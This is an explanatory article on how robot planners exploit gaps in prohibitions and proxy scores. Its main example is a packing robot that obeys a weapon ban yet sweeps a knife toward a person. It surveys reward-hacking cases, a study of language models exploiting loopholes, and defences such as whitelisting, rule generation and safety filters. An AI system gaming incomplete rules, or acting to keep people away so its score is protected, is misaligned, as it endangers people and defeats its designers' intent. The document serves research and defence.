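Suppose the designer forbids the packing robot to hold a weapon and sets a large penalty for doing so. The box stands on the far side of the pile, so the only clear space for pushing items aside is in front of the person. The robot can now choose a third plan, plan C, in which it grips a spatula, sweeps the knife off the pile towards the person, puts the spatula down and packs all ten items. Plan C breaks no rule because the gripper never holds a weapon and neither the arm nor the spatula touches anyone.

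| Plan | P = 0 | P = 4 | P = 50 | P = 1,000,000 | Infinite P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leave the knife alone | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B: lift the knife aside | 10 | 6 | −40 | −999,990 | −∞ |
| C: sweep the knife away with a spatula | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Plan C beats plan A for every value of P because the penalty affects only plans that enter the forbidden set. Raising P lowers the utility of plan B but not of plan C. Hard constraints and lexicographic orders fail in the same way. A hard constraint removes plan B but keeps plan C, and a lexicographic order ranks plan C, at (0, 10), above plan A, at (0, 7). Fixing this requires adding the missing clause to the rule.

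In this case the incomplete rule is worse than no rule. With P = 0, plans B and C tie, and any small penalty for movement makes the robot choose plan B, because fetching a spatula takes extra time. The robot would then carefully lift the knife over the box and lay it down on the far side. Under the prohibition, the loose knife instead slides towards somebody's hands.

### Why search finds the gap

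Suppose the rule permits 1,000 plans, of which 999 pack seven items or fewer and the last is plan C. A robot that chose at random would pick plan C once in 1,000 times, but a planner that scores every plan picks it every time. If the planner scores only a random sample, its chance of finding plan C is about 10% with 100 samples, 63% with 1,000 and over 99.99% with 10,000. A faster computer can score more samples, so it makes the same gap in the rule more dangerous.

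The planner is looking for the three extra items, and the score does not reward endangering the person. If the box were not in the way, sweeping the knife to the far side would also score 10, and a trivial difference such as a slightly shorter stroke would decide the direction.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes a robot arm that did something close to plan C. A search algorithm was looking for ways to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box clumsily. Instead, the search found a fast sweeping movement that struck the box at the right angle to force the fingers open and leave the box firmly in their grip. Removing an ability is different from penalising an act, but it had the same effect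 on the search, which found another way to get the result once the usual one was blocked.

### Kinds of gap

Prohibitions can be incomplete in several ways, and each leads to different behaviour.

| Gap | Rule as written | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted object | Never hold a knife or a gun | Lifts a chisel off the pile |
| Unlisted relation | Never hold a weapon | Pushes the knife, carries it on a tray, or hands it over by sliding the tray to someone |
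| Unlisted consequence | Never hold, push or carry a weapon | Pulls an item out from under the knife, which falls off the table |
| Unlisted time | No weapon in the gripper before or after any action | Lifts the knife and puts it aside within a single action |
| Missing exception | Never hold a weapon | Leaves a customer's sealed bread knife out of the box |

Which objects go unlisted depends partly on how the designer defines "weapon". Unlisted relations are easy to overlook because a formal rule usually covers only one relation. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), which describes a robot planner, gives the example of a constraint that no block may ever be placed on a fragile block. A robot could knock the fragile block off the table without violating that constraint.

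The planner's model may also omit a consequence that the rule doesn't list. If the model doesn't predict that the knife will fall, the planner neither seeks nor avoids the fall, and the accident is a matter of chance. But if the model predicts the fall, the planner can use the fall as a convenient way to get the knife off the pile.

Gaps in time often come from how planners represent a plan. In *SafeInferCom* (2026), for instance, a plan produces a sequence of states, one at the start and one after each action. If "move the knife aside" is a single action, the gripper is empty in the states before and after it. A prohibition on states in which the gripper holds a knife then never applies, even though the robot has carried the knife across the table.

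A missing exception makes the rule too broad, so the robot leaves the bread knife behind and loses a point. The designer learns of the mistake when the customer complains. The other gaps raise the score, so a designer who judges the robot by how many items it packs will mistake them for improvements.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

The obvious response to plan C is to add a rule against sweeping knives. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in an online encyclopedia covering AI alignment, argues that such repairs will keep failing. In steps, the argument is:

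1. The system chooses plans by their results, or by some other search that can come upon a similar plan when designers block the best one.
2. The space of possible plans is so rich that designers cannot be sure they have described every plan similar to the forbidden one.
3. Designers cannot give the system an exact definition of a good result, only a task score and some penalties.
4. The forbidden plan scored well, and a plan that closely resembles it may well share whatever earned the score.
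5. After each repair, the best remaining plan is therefore likely to be a close relative of the forbidden one and just as unwelcome.

Arbital illustrates this with an imagined AI system that maximises human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As its programmers make it more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so they add a penalty of 100 for that. The system turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that no penalty covers. Further repairs lead it to build a separate machine to administer heroin, pay people to do it, and run an advertising campaign for it. After the last repair, the system goes back to helping with the rubbish, and the problem seems to be solved. It later becomes too capable for the programmers to edit, and finds that it can alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

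The argument does not apply to every search. In tic-tac-toe, a designer who penalises playing in the centre can check that no other square plays almost the same role. Chess has far too many positions to check, but designers can define winning exactly, so they do not need to list the bad positions. Whether the argument applies to the packing robot depends on the robot's skills. If it can only pick up one object at a time and put it in one of three places, the planner cannot express plan C, and the designer may be able to examine every plan. Adding a sweeping skill creates a gap in the prohibition, even if the rule stays the same.

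The argument also assumes that the planner's search is strong enough to find plan C. A planner that only compares ten plans written by an engineer can choose plan C only if the engineer included it. This limited search no longer protects people once someone installs a better planner.

The claim about resemblance is the argument's weakest step, because a planner picks the highest-scoring permitted plan, which need not resemble the forbidden one. If the knife lies beside the pile and covers nothing, plan A packs all ten items, and the robot gains nothing by touching the knife. Problems are most likely when obeying the rule greatly lowers the robot's score, as when the knife covers several items.

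Experience with simulated agents supports the prediction that new exploits follow repairs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two teams learned to play hide-and-seek with movable walls, boxes and ramps. The playing area had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely. The researchers added outer walls and a penalty for leaving the area. Later, the seekers learned to climb onto boxes and "surf" on them to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders learned to force ramps out through the outer wall by pushing them into a corner at a certain angle.

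*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* contains a shorter example. Physicists used an evolutionary search to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. They corrected their model to prevent this, but the next result violated a different law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

Researchers collected these cases because they were surprising, so they are poor evidence of how often repairs fail. Many of the exploits also relied on simulator faults, such as one that let an agent push a ramp through a wall. A real robot could not use those faults, but it could carry out Plan C without them.

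### Learning the intention behind a few repairs

One reply is that a capable system should not need a separate rule for every variation. A new shop assistant told not to throw a knife to a colleague or slide it across the counter will soon work out that they should keep loose blades away from people. A robot could likewise treat its list of prohibitions as examples of a broader rule.

Arbital answers that such rules seem simple to people only because people already have the concepts. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated boundary, and a few labelled examples would not be enough to locate it.

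This answer is somewhat weaker now that language models have learned many human concepts from text. But a system can recognise what people want without acting on it. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as they could while complying with any request. A user then asked for "some" of them. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 70B predicted every time that the user wanted more than one. But when it had to act, it handed over just one object in 318 of 480 trials, including some where it had 10,000.

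The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the instructions gave them a reason to give away little. Some behaved better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, gave away more than one object, although it was among the models that more often exploited rules with two possible readings, such as a tax law that combined "and" with "or". The experiment also did not test learning from a list of repairs. It is relevant to a planner because understanding the designer's intention, like recognising the danger in the banana task, helps only if it changes the score or removes plans.

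Dharna and colleagues argue that the common sense of large pretrained models has not ended such failures, but one of their cases partly supports the reply. Researchers trained Minecraft agents, starting from models that had learned from videos of people playing. A glitch allowed an agent to make a tool appear in its inventory without crafting it, and the reward counted this as success. An agent whose model had learned from videos of all kinds of play exploited the glitch, but one whose model had learned only from the opening minutes, when people craft basic tools properly, did not. The researchers thought the second agent had picked up stronger habits for those steps. Human examples may therefore steer a robot away from a gap when they cover the situation well, but few videos show people clearing knives off a pile beside a colleague's hand.

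In the comments on Arbital's article, a reader named Paul accepts the argument but doubts its importance. He thinks people are unlikely ever to build systems that maximise a score and exclude bad solutions with improvised penalties, because that approach looks hopeless. The article's author expects advanced systems to end up maximising something over a rich space of plans anyway. The disagreement matters less for robot planners, because many already maximise a task score minus penalties.

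### When the score leaves something out

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, has said that if an objective depends on only some variables, a system will often set the others to extreme values. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute quotes him in the talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove under what conditions this happens and under what conditions it does harm.

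In this model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, s₁ to s_L, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. A shared resource limits the attributes to values where R(s) ≤ 0, and R also rises with each attribute. Once the resource runs out, improving one attribute means giving up some of another. Each attribute i has a minimum value b_i.

In place of U, the robot receives a proxy utility that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot changes the world gradually and, in the long run, raises the proxy as high as the resource allows.

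The first theorem is that if a robot's changes settle to a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase the robot's score, so the state would not be final.

This may be harmless if the minimum is not very bad. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the robot can leave the person as badly off as one likes:

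- **Bounded good states:** for every level u, the set of possible states with U ≥ u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Pushing any attribute far enough in either direction therefore leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u.
- **A low minimum:** at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

This result holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if the set is bounded. The typical cause is diminishing returns. Each further improvement in a mentioned attribute is worth less to the person, while the robot keeps giving up something else to get it.

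Let x be a robot arm's packing speed and y the safety of people nearby. Both take up the arm's time, so x + y cannot exceed 11. To the designer, a level s of either attribute is worth 2√(s + 1) − 2 if s is at least zero, and s if s is negative. Zero is an arbitrary reference point. The robot's score includes only the value of speed.

| Speed x | Safety y | Robot's score | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
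| 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 15 | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| 24 | −13 | 8 | −5 |
| 35 | −24 | 10 | −14 |

The designer's utility rises at first, to about 6.2 when both attributes are 5.5, and then falls while the robot's score keeps improving. The final state depends on how low safety can go. If safety cannot fall below 5, the robot stops at a speed of 6 and leaves the designer slightly better off than at the start. If safety can fall to −24, the robot reaches the state in the last row.

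Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that every gain in the proxy is a real gain if the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute exactly where it was and the proxy values the mentioned ones as the person does. In the example, a robot that starts at (3, 8) cannot raise speed, because no time is left over. From (3, 6), it can raise speed to 5 while safety stays at 6.

Another remedy lets the person check the robot at regular intervals and change the proxy or switch the robot off. By itself this guarantees very little, because the robot might sacrifice much safety for a tiny gain in speed before the next check. Switching it off immediately then gives the best guaranteed result. The remedy works if the robot is efficient, meaning that it gives up an unmentioned attribute only when it uses the freed resource for a mentioned one.

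The person should then include in the proxy the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of the resource. At (3, 8), the marginal utility per unit is 0.5 for speed and 0.33 for safety, so the proxy should include speed. At (5.5, 5.5) the two are equal, and the person should stop the robot. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the person to react, and it must not interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) therefore lists the work among proposals for limiting how strongly a system optimises.

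Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. If, at every check, the proxy includes the attributes that yield the most and the least utility per unit of the resource, and the robot holds all others constant, the process converges to the best possible state. With only two attributes, this means telling the robot about both, but with more, the robot may have to hold constant many attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is difficult.

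### How much of this applies to one box

The packing robot's score is incomplete because it omits the safety of the person's hands. A serious injury is far worse than a few unpacked items, so the minimum for hand safety is low enough to matter. The theorem's other assumptions fit this case less well.

The proxy in the theorem rises with every improvement in the attributes it includes, whereas the packing score stops rising at 10. Once the knife is off the pile, the robot gains nothing by pushing the knife further, so it reduces safety only as far as the last three items require, not to its minimum. The penalty is also a step, so it does not rise continuously as the theorem requires. The trade in the proof can still occur among permitted plans. Plan C, for example, gives up some of the person's safety for three items.

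Only some versions of the task involve the shared resource. If the robot has unlimited time and clear space on both sides, it can move the knife safely and still pack everything. Moving carefully then neither lowers nor raises its score. If the score includes the number of boxes packed per hour, every second spent on care lowers it. A robot that packs boxes all day and is scored this way is much closer to the case the theorem describes than one that packs a single box.

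Soares gives a reason not to rely too heavily on a cap. In his example, the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia* scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The score omits terms that the broom's owner cares about, such as −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 for a death. The score is capped at 1, but the broom maximises its expected score, so it can gain by fetching more water in case of a leak even when it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full.

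Suppose the packing robot has filled its box and estimates a 0.1% chance that a passer-by will knock all ten items out before the system records the score. Preventing this is worth 0.01 points, so without a penalty for movement, the robot has a reason to keep people away from the table. A penalty of 0.05 points per movement outweighs that gain, and the robot stops. A small movement penalty can therefore keep a robot with a capped task from acting further, provided that the remaining gains are smaller than the penalty. It does not prevent plan C, which gains three points.

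### Rules translated from ordinary language

Many current robots receive their rules as sentences, which a language model converts into a form a planner can use. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) review this step in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation that covers work up to April 2026. Some systems convert a restriction into a spatial map of penalties, some into a symbolic description of the problem, and some into criteria for rejecting plans.

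Suppose the owner says, "Pack everything, but be careful with the knife, because Anna is working here." A language model might translate the warning as

□ ¬holding(knife)

where □ means "at every step" and ¬ means "not". Plan C satisfies this formula exactly, and Anna does not appear in it. Kim and colleagues' survey calls this an under-constraint. The translation misses something that the user took for granted, and the planner can then meet the formula while defeating its purpose. Over-constraint is the opposite error. If the translation says that the knife must never move and also that all ten items must be in the box, the planner may find no plan at all.

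Checks on the translation can miss an omission. Some systems ensure that the formula is grammatical, but an incomplete formula such as □ ¬holding(knife) can pass that check. Others estimate the translation's reliability and request help when the estimate is low, but a model can assign high confidence to a formula that is too narrow.

The survey also describes vacuous satisfaction, in which a plan meets a conditional rule only because the condition never comes true. Suppose the knife must lie still whenever the camera detects a hand. If the robot's own arm blocks the camera's view during the sweep, the camera detects no hand, so plan C complies with the rule.

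Formal verification has the same limit. The verifier in *SafeInferCom* classifies every plan as unsafe, safe but short of the goal, or valid. If the goal is to pack all ten items and the only safety rule is the formula above, plan B is unsafe, plan A is safe but falls short, and plan C is valid. The verifier would reject the plan the designer wanted and approve the one that sends a blade towards Anna. *SafeInferCom* acknowledges that its guarantee holds only relative to the specification given to the verifier and does not cover omissions in the model. Kim and colleagues likewise distinguish a plan that is correct relative to its specification from a robot that is safe.

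A robot that chooses from a prepared list of safety constraints can still fail to select one it needs. According to *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026), an incomplete selection may still lead to an unsafe plan, so its system checks the scene and the plan again for missing constraints before the robot moves.

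## How missing prohibitions are found and enforced

Plan C succeeds because anything not prohibited is allowed. One remedy is to reverse this default and allow the robot to make only the changes on a list. Designers can instead keep the prohibitions and look for missing ones, either by asking people or by having a language model write more rules. They can also add a check outside the planner, or train the model that controls the robot to stop when it sees a hazard.

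### Allowing only listed changes

In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), the AI safety researcher TurnTrout reverses the default with whitelisting, which penalizes a robot for any change that isn't on a list of acceptable ones. The robot divides the scene into objects and estimates the probability that each object belongs to each class. If an action shifts 90% of the probability for some object from "vase" to "shards", the robot incurs a penalty proportional to that 90%, unless that change is on the list. A supervisor builds the list by showing the robot videos of acceptable changes. The robot avoids breaking vases by default, so nobody has to think of them in advance.

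TurnTrout compared two learning agents in 100 randomly generated grid worlds. Both earned their reward by reaching a goal quickly, and neither had a specific penalty for breaking things. The ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases. With reasonable levels of simulated sensor noise, the whitelisting agent completed every world without breaking any. The test suited the method because the agent could recognise a vase breaking as a change of class.

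This version would not stop plan C, because sliding a knife across a table does not turn it into a different object. The robot would incur a penalty only if it predicted that the blade would injure a healthy hand. To penalize the sweep itself, the designer has to count changes of position too. Suppose something covers three of the ten items, and moving any object that is not on the list subtracts 50 from the score. The table gives the highest score the packing robot can reach under three rules.

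| Object covering three items | Never hold a weapon | Only the ten items may move | The ten items and cloth may move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | 10, by plan C | 7 | 7 |
| Folded towel | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Spatula | 10 | 7 | 7 |

When the designer forgets something, the whitelist loses three items, but the ban on weapons can lead to a cut hand. TurnTrout argues that an incomplete whitelist leads to missed opportunities but not unsafe behaviour. This is true only if every permitted change is harmless however the robot makes it. A rule allowing items to move into the box also allows the robot to throw a jar past someone's face, and a rule allowing cloth to move also allows it to move a towel with the knife rolled up inside.

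The list of approved changes can be short for a packing robot, but a cooking robot has to cut, melt, mix and throw away things, and its supervisor would have to approve each kind of change.

Another problem is what TurnTrout calls clinginess. The robot is penalised for a change no matter who makes it, so if Anna picks up the knife to put it away, the robot loses points and has a reason to stop her. Its easiest way to avoid such losses may be to lock the relevant objects away. A penalty for a person's presence has the same fault. The designer can reduce clinginess by penalising only changes beyond those that would have happened if the robot had done nothing, although TurnTrout did not consider the problem solved.

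The method also has smaller gaps. It treats slight shifts in probability as sensor noise and ignores them, so a robot could escape the penalty by making a forbidden change slowly. It also misses changes that don't alter an object's class, such as wiping a hard drive with a magnet. One commenter objected that whitelisting would help with housecleaning robots but not obviously with superintelligence, a limitation that doesn't matter for a robot that packs boxes.

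### Asking which changes are allowed

A robot can ask before it gives up on a blocked plan. TurnTrout suggests this when one unlisted change blocks many good plans. In 2018, Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh proposed minimax-regret querying as a way to choose the questions. The robot treats every feature of unknown status as one it must not change. It then asks the questions that leave the smallest possible regret, which is the gap between what it achieves and what it could have achieved had it known all the answers.

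Suppose a towel covers three items, a notebook covers another one, and the robot can ask only one question about whether it may move an object. It asks about the towel, because it would then needlessly leave behind at most one item, the one under the notebook. If it asked about the notebook instead, it might needlessly leave three. It never asks about a lamp in the corner, because no good plan involves moving the lamp.

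The method saves people from approving a long list, but a short question can leave out details they need to answer it. If the robot asks whether the knife may change position, Anna may picture plan B and say yes, but her answer also permits plan C. Before answering, she would need to know where the knife will go, how fast, and who will be in front of it.

In inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, the robot treats the designer's written score as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. If no test table had a knife on it, the packing score worked equally well whether the designer would have valued a moved knife at 0, −5 or −50. On a table with a knife, plans B and C could therefore be worth 10, 5 or −40 to the designer, while plan A is worth 7 in each case. A planner that guards against the worst case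 chooses plan A, as does one that weights the three values equally, since plans B and C then average −8.3.

The robot becomes cautious about knives without a rule about them, but it becomes equally cautious about towels if the test tables had no towels. Its caution about knives also requires "a moved knife" to be among the features that might matter.

### Asking about what the teaching left out

The same dependence limits a newer method. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot first learns a score from demonstrations. Someone guiding a robot arm through a kitchen while it holds a knife may steer carefully around the stove but pay less attention to the people. The robot then looks for features that the demonstrator controlled poorly. It keeps what it learned about the stove, discards what it learned about distance to people, and assumes that irrelevant features,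 such as distance to a sponge, have weights near zero.

The robot then shows the person two movements and asks which is better. It models the answer as

P(person prefers A) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where R is a movement's score, the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. If A scores 2 points more than B, the robot expects the person to choose A 88% of the time. It picks the pair of movements whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. Because it is uncertain mainly about the poorly taught features, it tends to pick movements that differ in those. It can also tell the person which feature to concentrate on.

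In simulations with a robot arm, the method recovered the intended score faster than a standard approach that treated all demonstrations as equally reliable. On average, it was 13.0% better after five questions and 11.3% better after ten, with a largest lead of 30.8%. In a study with 12 people, the corrected starting beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned score, and together they improved it further. Participants also found the questions easier with an explanation. However, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features, so the study did not test whether the robot can find them itself.

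Asking only about the neglected feature can eventually hurt a robot's performance. In simulations where one feature was missing, the scores of robots that gave explanations rose and then fell, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the feature the robot had named.

Merker and colleagues assume that someone has supplied a list of candidate features, so the method can find neglected features on the list but not features missing from it. If the list includes the distance between the gripper and Anna's hand but not the distance between the knife and her hand, the robot cannot ask the question that would expose plan C. The method also learns a weight for each feature, which lets the robot trade that feature off against others. A designer who wants a prohibition has to add the step function afterwards.

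The researchers showed the movements in simulation because carrying out arbitrary movements near people would be unsafe. Filtering out the dangerous movements would also remove the examples people most need to reject. According to earlier work they cite, scores learned from such filtered examples are too high for behaviour that people dislike.

### Robot constitutions

People tire of answering questions, but a language model can write thousands of rules without questioning anyone. A robot constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language that designers put at the start of every request to the model. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) derived their rules from pictures of imagined dangers. They began with photographs of ordinary homes and offices. A model proposed a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table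 or a small child beside the robot, and an image generator drew it in. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones. One rule forbade pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.

To find gaps in a rule, the model generates a situation in which following the rule would be wrong, rewrites the rule to cover it, and repeats. For one generated constitution, these amendments raised agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best constitution reached 84.3%, higher than human-written constitutions or no constitution.

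These figures come from the ASIMOV benchmark, which the same researchers built from the edited pictures, hospital reports of injuries and ethical dilemmas. For each scene, the model classifies an instruction as undesirable or not. With 84.3% agreement, its answers still differ from people's on about one instruction in six. The benchmark also tests only the instructions. In plan C, the instruction "Pack all ten items" is acceptable, and the danger appears only in the steps.

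Amending a prohibition can change what kind of rule it is. In one example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, which rules out life-saving surgery. The amended law instead requires the robot to minimise harm. A surgical robot needs such an exception, but the amended law is now a goal rather than a side constraint.

Sermanet and colleagues also give two reasons to write rules down rather than rely on a model's common sense. Small, fast models may lack the knowledge, and people can read, edit and agree on a text. Hundt, Azeem and colleagues provided further evidence for written rules in 2025, when they reported that every language model they tested approved at least one command that could lead a robot to cause serious harm.

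### Six principles and a graph of plans

Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, derive rules for each new scene from six fixed principles. The robot must:

- respect people's privacy;
- respect their property and spaces;
- never physically harm anyone;
- never create or ignore a hazardous condition;
- handle objects carefully; and
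- keep paths and exits clear.

Their system, RuleGraph, gives a language model these principles along with a list of the objects present and the robot's skills, but not the user's instruction. The model writes conditional rules, such as never touching a person while holding a knife. The system then splits the instruction into parts, discards the harmful ones and sets a goal based on the rest.

The model makes a separate plan for each relevant rule, and a judge checks that plan against the rule. The system merges the plans in pairs, checking each merged plan against both sets of rules, until one plan satisfies them all. The judge never sees the planner's explanation of why a plan is safe, so a persuasive argument cannot influence the verdict.

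Every system in the comparison used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. One test had 70 harmful instructions that the robot should refuse. The other had 97 longer instructions, most of which mixed ordinary steps with a harmful one. A robot handled a mixed instruction correctly only if it completed all the ordinary steps and left out the harmful one.

| System | Harm in plan, 70 instructions | Handled correctly, 70 instructions | Harm in plan, 97 instructions | Handled correctly, 97 instructions |
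|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 98.6% | 1.4% | 100% | 0% |
| One plan and one judge | 4.3% | 87.1% | 14.4% | 18.6% |
| RoboGuard | 5.7% | 82.9% | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 2.9% | 94.3% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 98.6% | 0% | 83.5% |

RuleGraph also completed all 40 entirely safe instructions. When the researchers gave all the rules to a single planning step, 2.1% of the plans for the longer instructions included the harm and only 67.0% were correct. Planning for each rule separately therefore helped.

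Every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard, an earlier system, resulted from a wrongly generated rule. In one case, a user asked the robot to leave an oven running with its door open, and the language model wrote a rule against switching the oven off. In another, the rule forbade switching off a carbon monoxide detector but not unplugging it, which also disables it. This gap is the same kind as in a ban on holding knives that permits sweeping them.

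Zero harmful plans out of 97 is a good result, but a system that produced harmful plans 3% of the time would get the same result about one time in twenty. The robot in the longer test had only nine skills, including grabbing, opening and putting down objects. It could not sweep, so nothing like plan C could occur. RuleGraph also received an exact list of the objects present, which a real robot would have to work out from its cameras.

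The way the system selects rules also has a weakness, because it drops any rule that would make a legitimate part of the instruction impossible. If it accepted "pack all ten items" as legitimate, it might drop a rule against moving blades near people, because that rule would prevent the robot from packing the last three items.

### A library of rules and an inspector

*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* keeps its rules in a library, from which a small model selects those that apply to the task and scene. In a test on 150 combinations of task and scene, with 93 candidate rules, the model selected 37% of the rules that people considered necessary, and only 40% of its selections were necessary. A standard search for rules with similar wording did worse, at 24% and 26%. The model's selection was exactly right in only four of the 150 cases.

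A second model, the inspector, therefore checks each plan against the camera image. If the plan is unsafe, the inspector writes out the full set of rules that should apply, including any missing from the library, and the planner tries again. After three failures, the robot calls for human help. On 30 new scenes, the best of three trained inspectors reached the right verdict 97.7% of the time and restored 98.1% of the missing rules. Its whole correction matched the expected answer for 67.1% of the failed plans it caught, compared with 35.3% for the weakest inspector.

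The complete system did less well when it had to learn as it worked. It went through 50 scenes in groups of ten and learned from its corrections after each group. A person judged the final plan both safe and complete in 30% of scenes in the first group, then 40%, 20%, 20% and 50%. With ten scenes per group, these percentages differ by only a few scenes and do not establish a steady improvement. The share of necessary rules the system selected rose from zero to 46%, then fell to 23% in the last group.

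In one demonstration, a user asked a real robot to put a roll of tape on a shelf. The system detected scissors nearby, so the robot first picked them up and put them in a brush pot. This is plan B with scissors, and a rule against holding sharp objects would forbid it.

### The wet-floor sign

Rules can also come directly from camera images. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system for mobile robots that enter unfamiliar buildings. One model interprets the images, names the relevant objects and surfaces, and marks regions such as "on the floor", "around the sign" and "between the cones" as safe or unsafe. Another model finds those regions in the image, and a controller keeps the robot inside the safe area while changing its planned movement as little as possible.

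The researchers tested the system in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In half of the 60 trials, the robot's ordinary controller steered it towards a danger, such as a working forklift. All the systems in the table used the same controller to enforce their rules.

| Source of the rules | Prevented the unsafe movement | Completed the safe task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 96.6% | 100% |
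| CORE | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| Language model, before seeing the scene | 16.6% | 93.3% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 0% | 100% |

General rules written in advance, such as avoiding signs of danger, prevented few of the unsafe movements, which supports writing rules for each scene. On a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 86.6% of trials, and most failures came from mislocating the regions.

In one of the hospital trials, CORE missed a wet-floor sign that was clearly visible in the image. The model listed the floor, a rubbish bin and a table, and its output stated that no wider safety zone was needed because there were no hazards. It detected the sign in the other four trials of the same task. The controller worked correctly in all five, but in the failed trial the model had given it no rule about the sign to enforce.

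CORE already works partly like a whitelist, since it counts a surface as safe only if the model marks it as safe. This did not help with the wet floor, because the list included "floor", which covered the wet part too.

Ravichandran and colleagues also calculate a guarantee that the robot will complete at least 90% of its journeys safely. They assume that the model has roughly a 75% chance of detecting a danger in each image, and that the robot takes about three images before it reaches the danger. If the misses were independent, the model would miss the danger in all three images only 1.6% of the time. But a sign that is hard to recognise in one image is probably hard to recognise in the next, and they acknowledge that their calculation is not cautious on this point. If the model always missed the danger in a quarter of situations, they could guarantee only 75%.

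### Filters that take instructions

CORE's controller is a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and blocks or changes the dangerous ones. It works with any planner, so designers can keep it when they replace the planner. Several recent filters also accept new prohibitions in ordinary language.

*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a filter for mobile robots. A language model translates each instruction into a form with five fields: the type of rule, the object, the distance to keep, and the maximum speeds for moving and turning. "Be quiet around the bed" might become a speed limit near the bed. If an instruction is ambiguous or conflicts with another, the model should ask for clarification. The filter simulates many possible movements and intervenes when the planned movement comes too close to breaking a rule.

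People can read the completed form and correct it, but it has no field for what happens to other objects. If a packing robot used the same form, the warning about Anna and the knife might be recorded as a minimum distance and a speed limit around Anna. The arm could obey both limits and still send the knife sliding towards her from outside that distance.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a filter that responds to instructions such as "avoid the wine bottle" directly. During training, the filter learns from the margin

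h = d − d_min

where d is the distance between the named object and the robot, including anything in its gripper, and d_min is the smallest distance allowed. The filter estimates the lowest margin that would follow from an action if the robot then did its best to stay safe. If the estimate is too low, the filter looks for the closest action that is safe enough.

The researchers tested it on 50 scenes per task. One version received the exact positions of all objects, and the other used camera images.

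| Task and result | No filter | Exact positions | Camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: hit a forbidden object | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block: finished the task | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: hit a forbidden object | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wiping a table: share of dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |

The filter reduced collisions but was far from preventing them, and the robot got much less done. Part of the difficulty is that one filter has to cover many prohibitions. In the wiping task, using a separate filter for each object, given exact positions, reduced collisions to 18%. In another test, where the robot moved a block using camera images, it hit a forbidden object in 26% of trials when the object was familiar from training and in 52% when it was new.

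Under this distance rule, plan C would violate "avoid the knife", because the spatula in the gripper touches the knife, but it would not violate "avoid Anna's hand", because neither the arm nor the spatula comes near her. In another experiment, Tabbara and colleagues counted any disturbance of a protected object as a violation, even if the robot caused it by pushing something else into the object. This broader definition would cover a case where the robot pushed the knife into Anna's hand.

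The researchers asked eleven models to apply the broader definition to camera images, half of which contained a violation. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the violations, and GPT-5.5 recognised 52.8%. Two models called every image safe, so they were right about 50% of the images. The researchers considered none of the models reliable enough to define violations for their filter, so they trained it with the distance rule.

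### Checking each step of a general-purpose model

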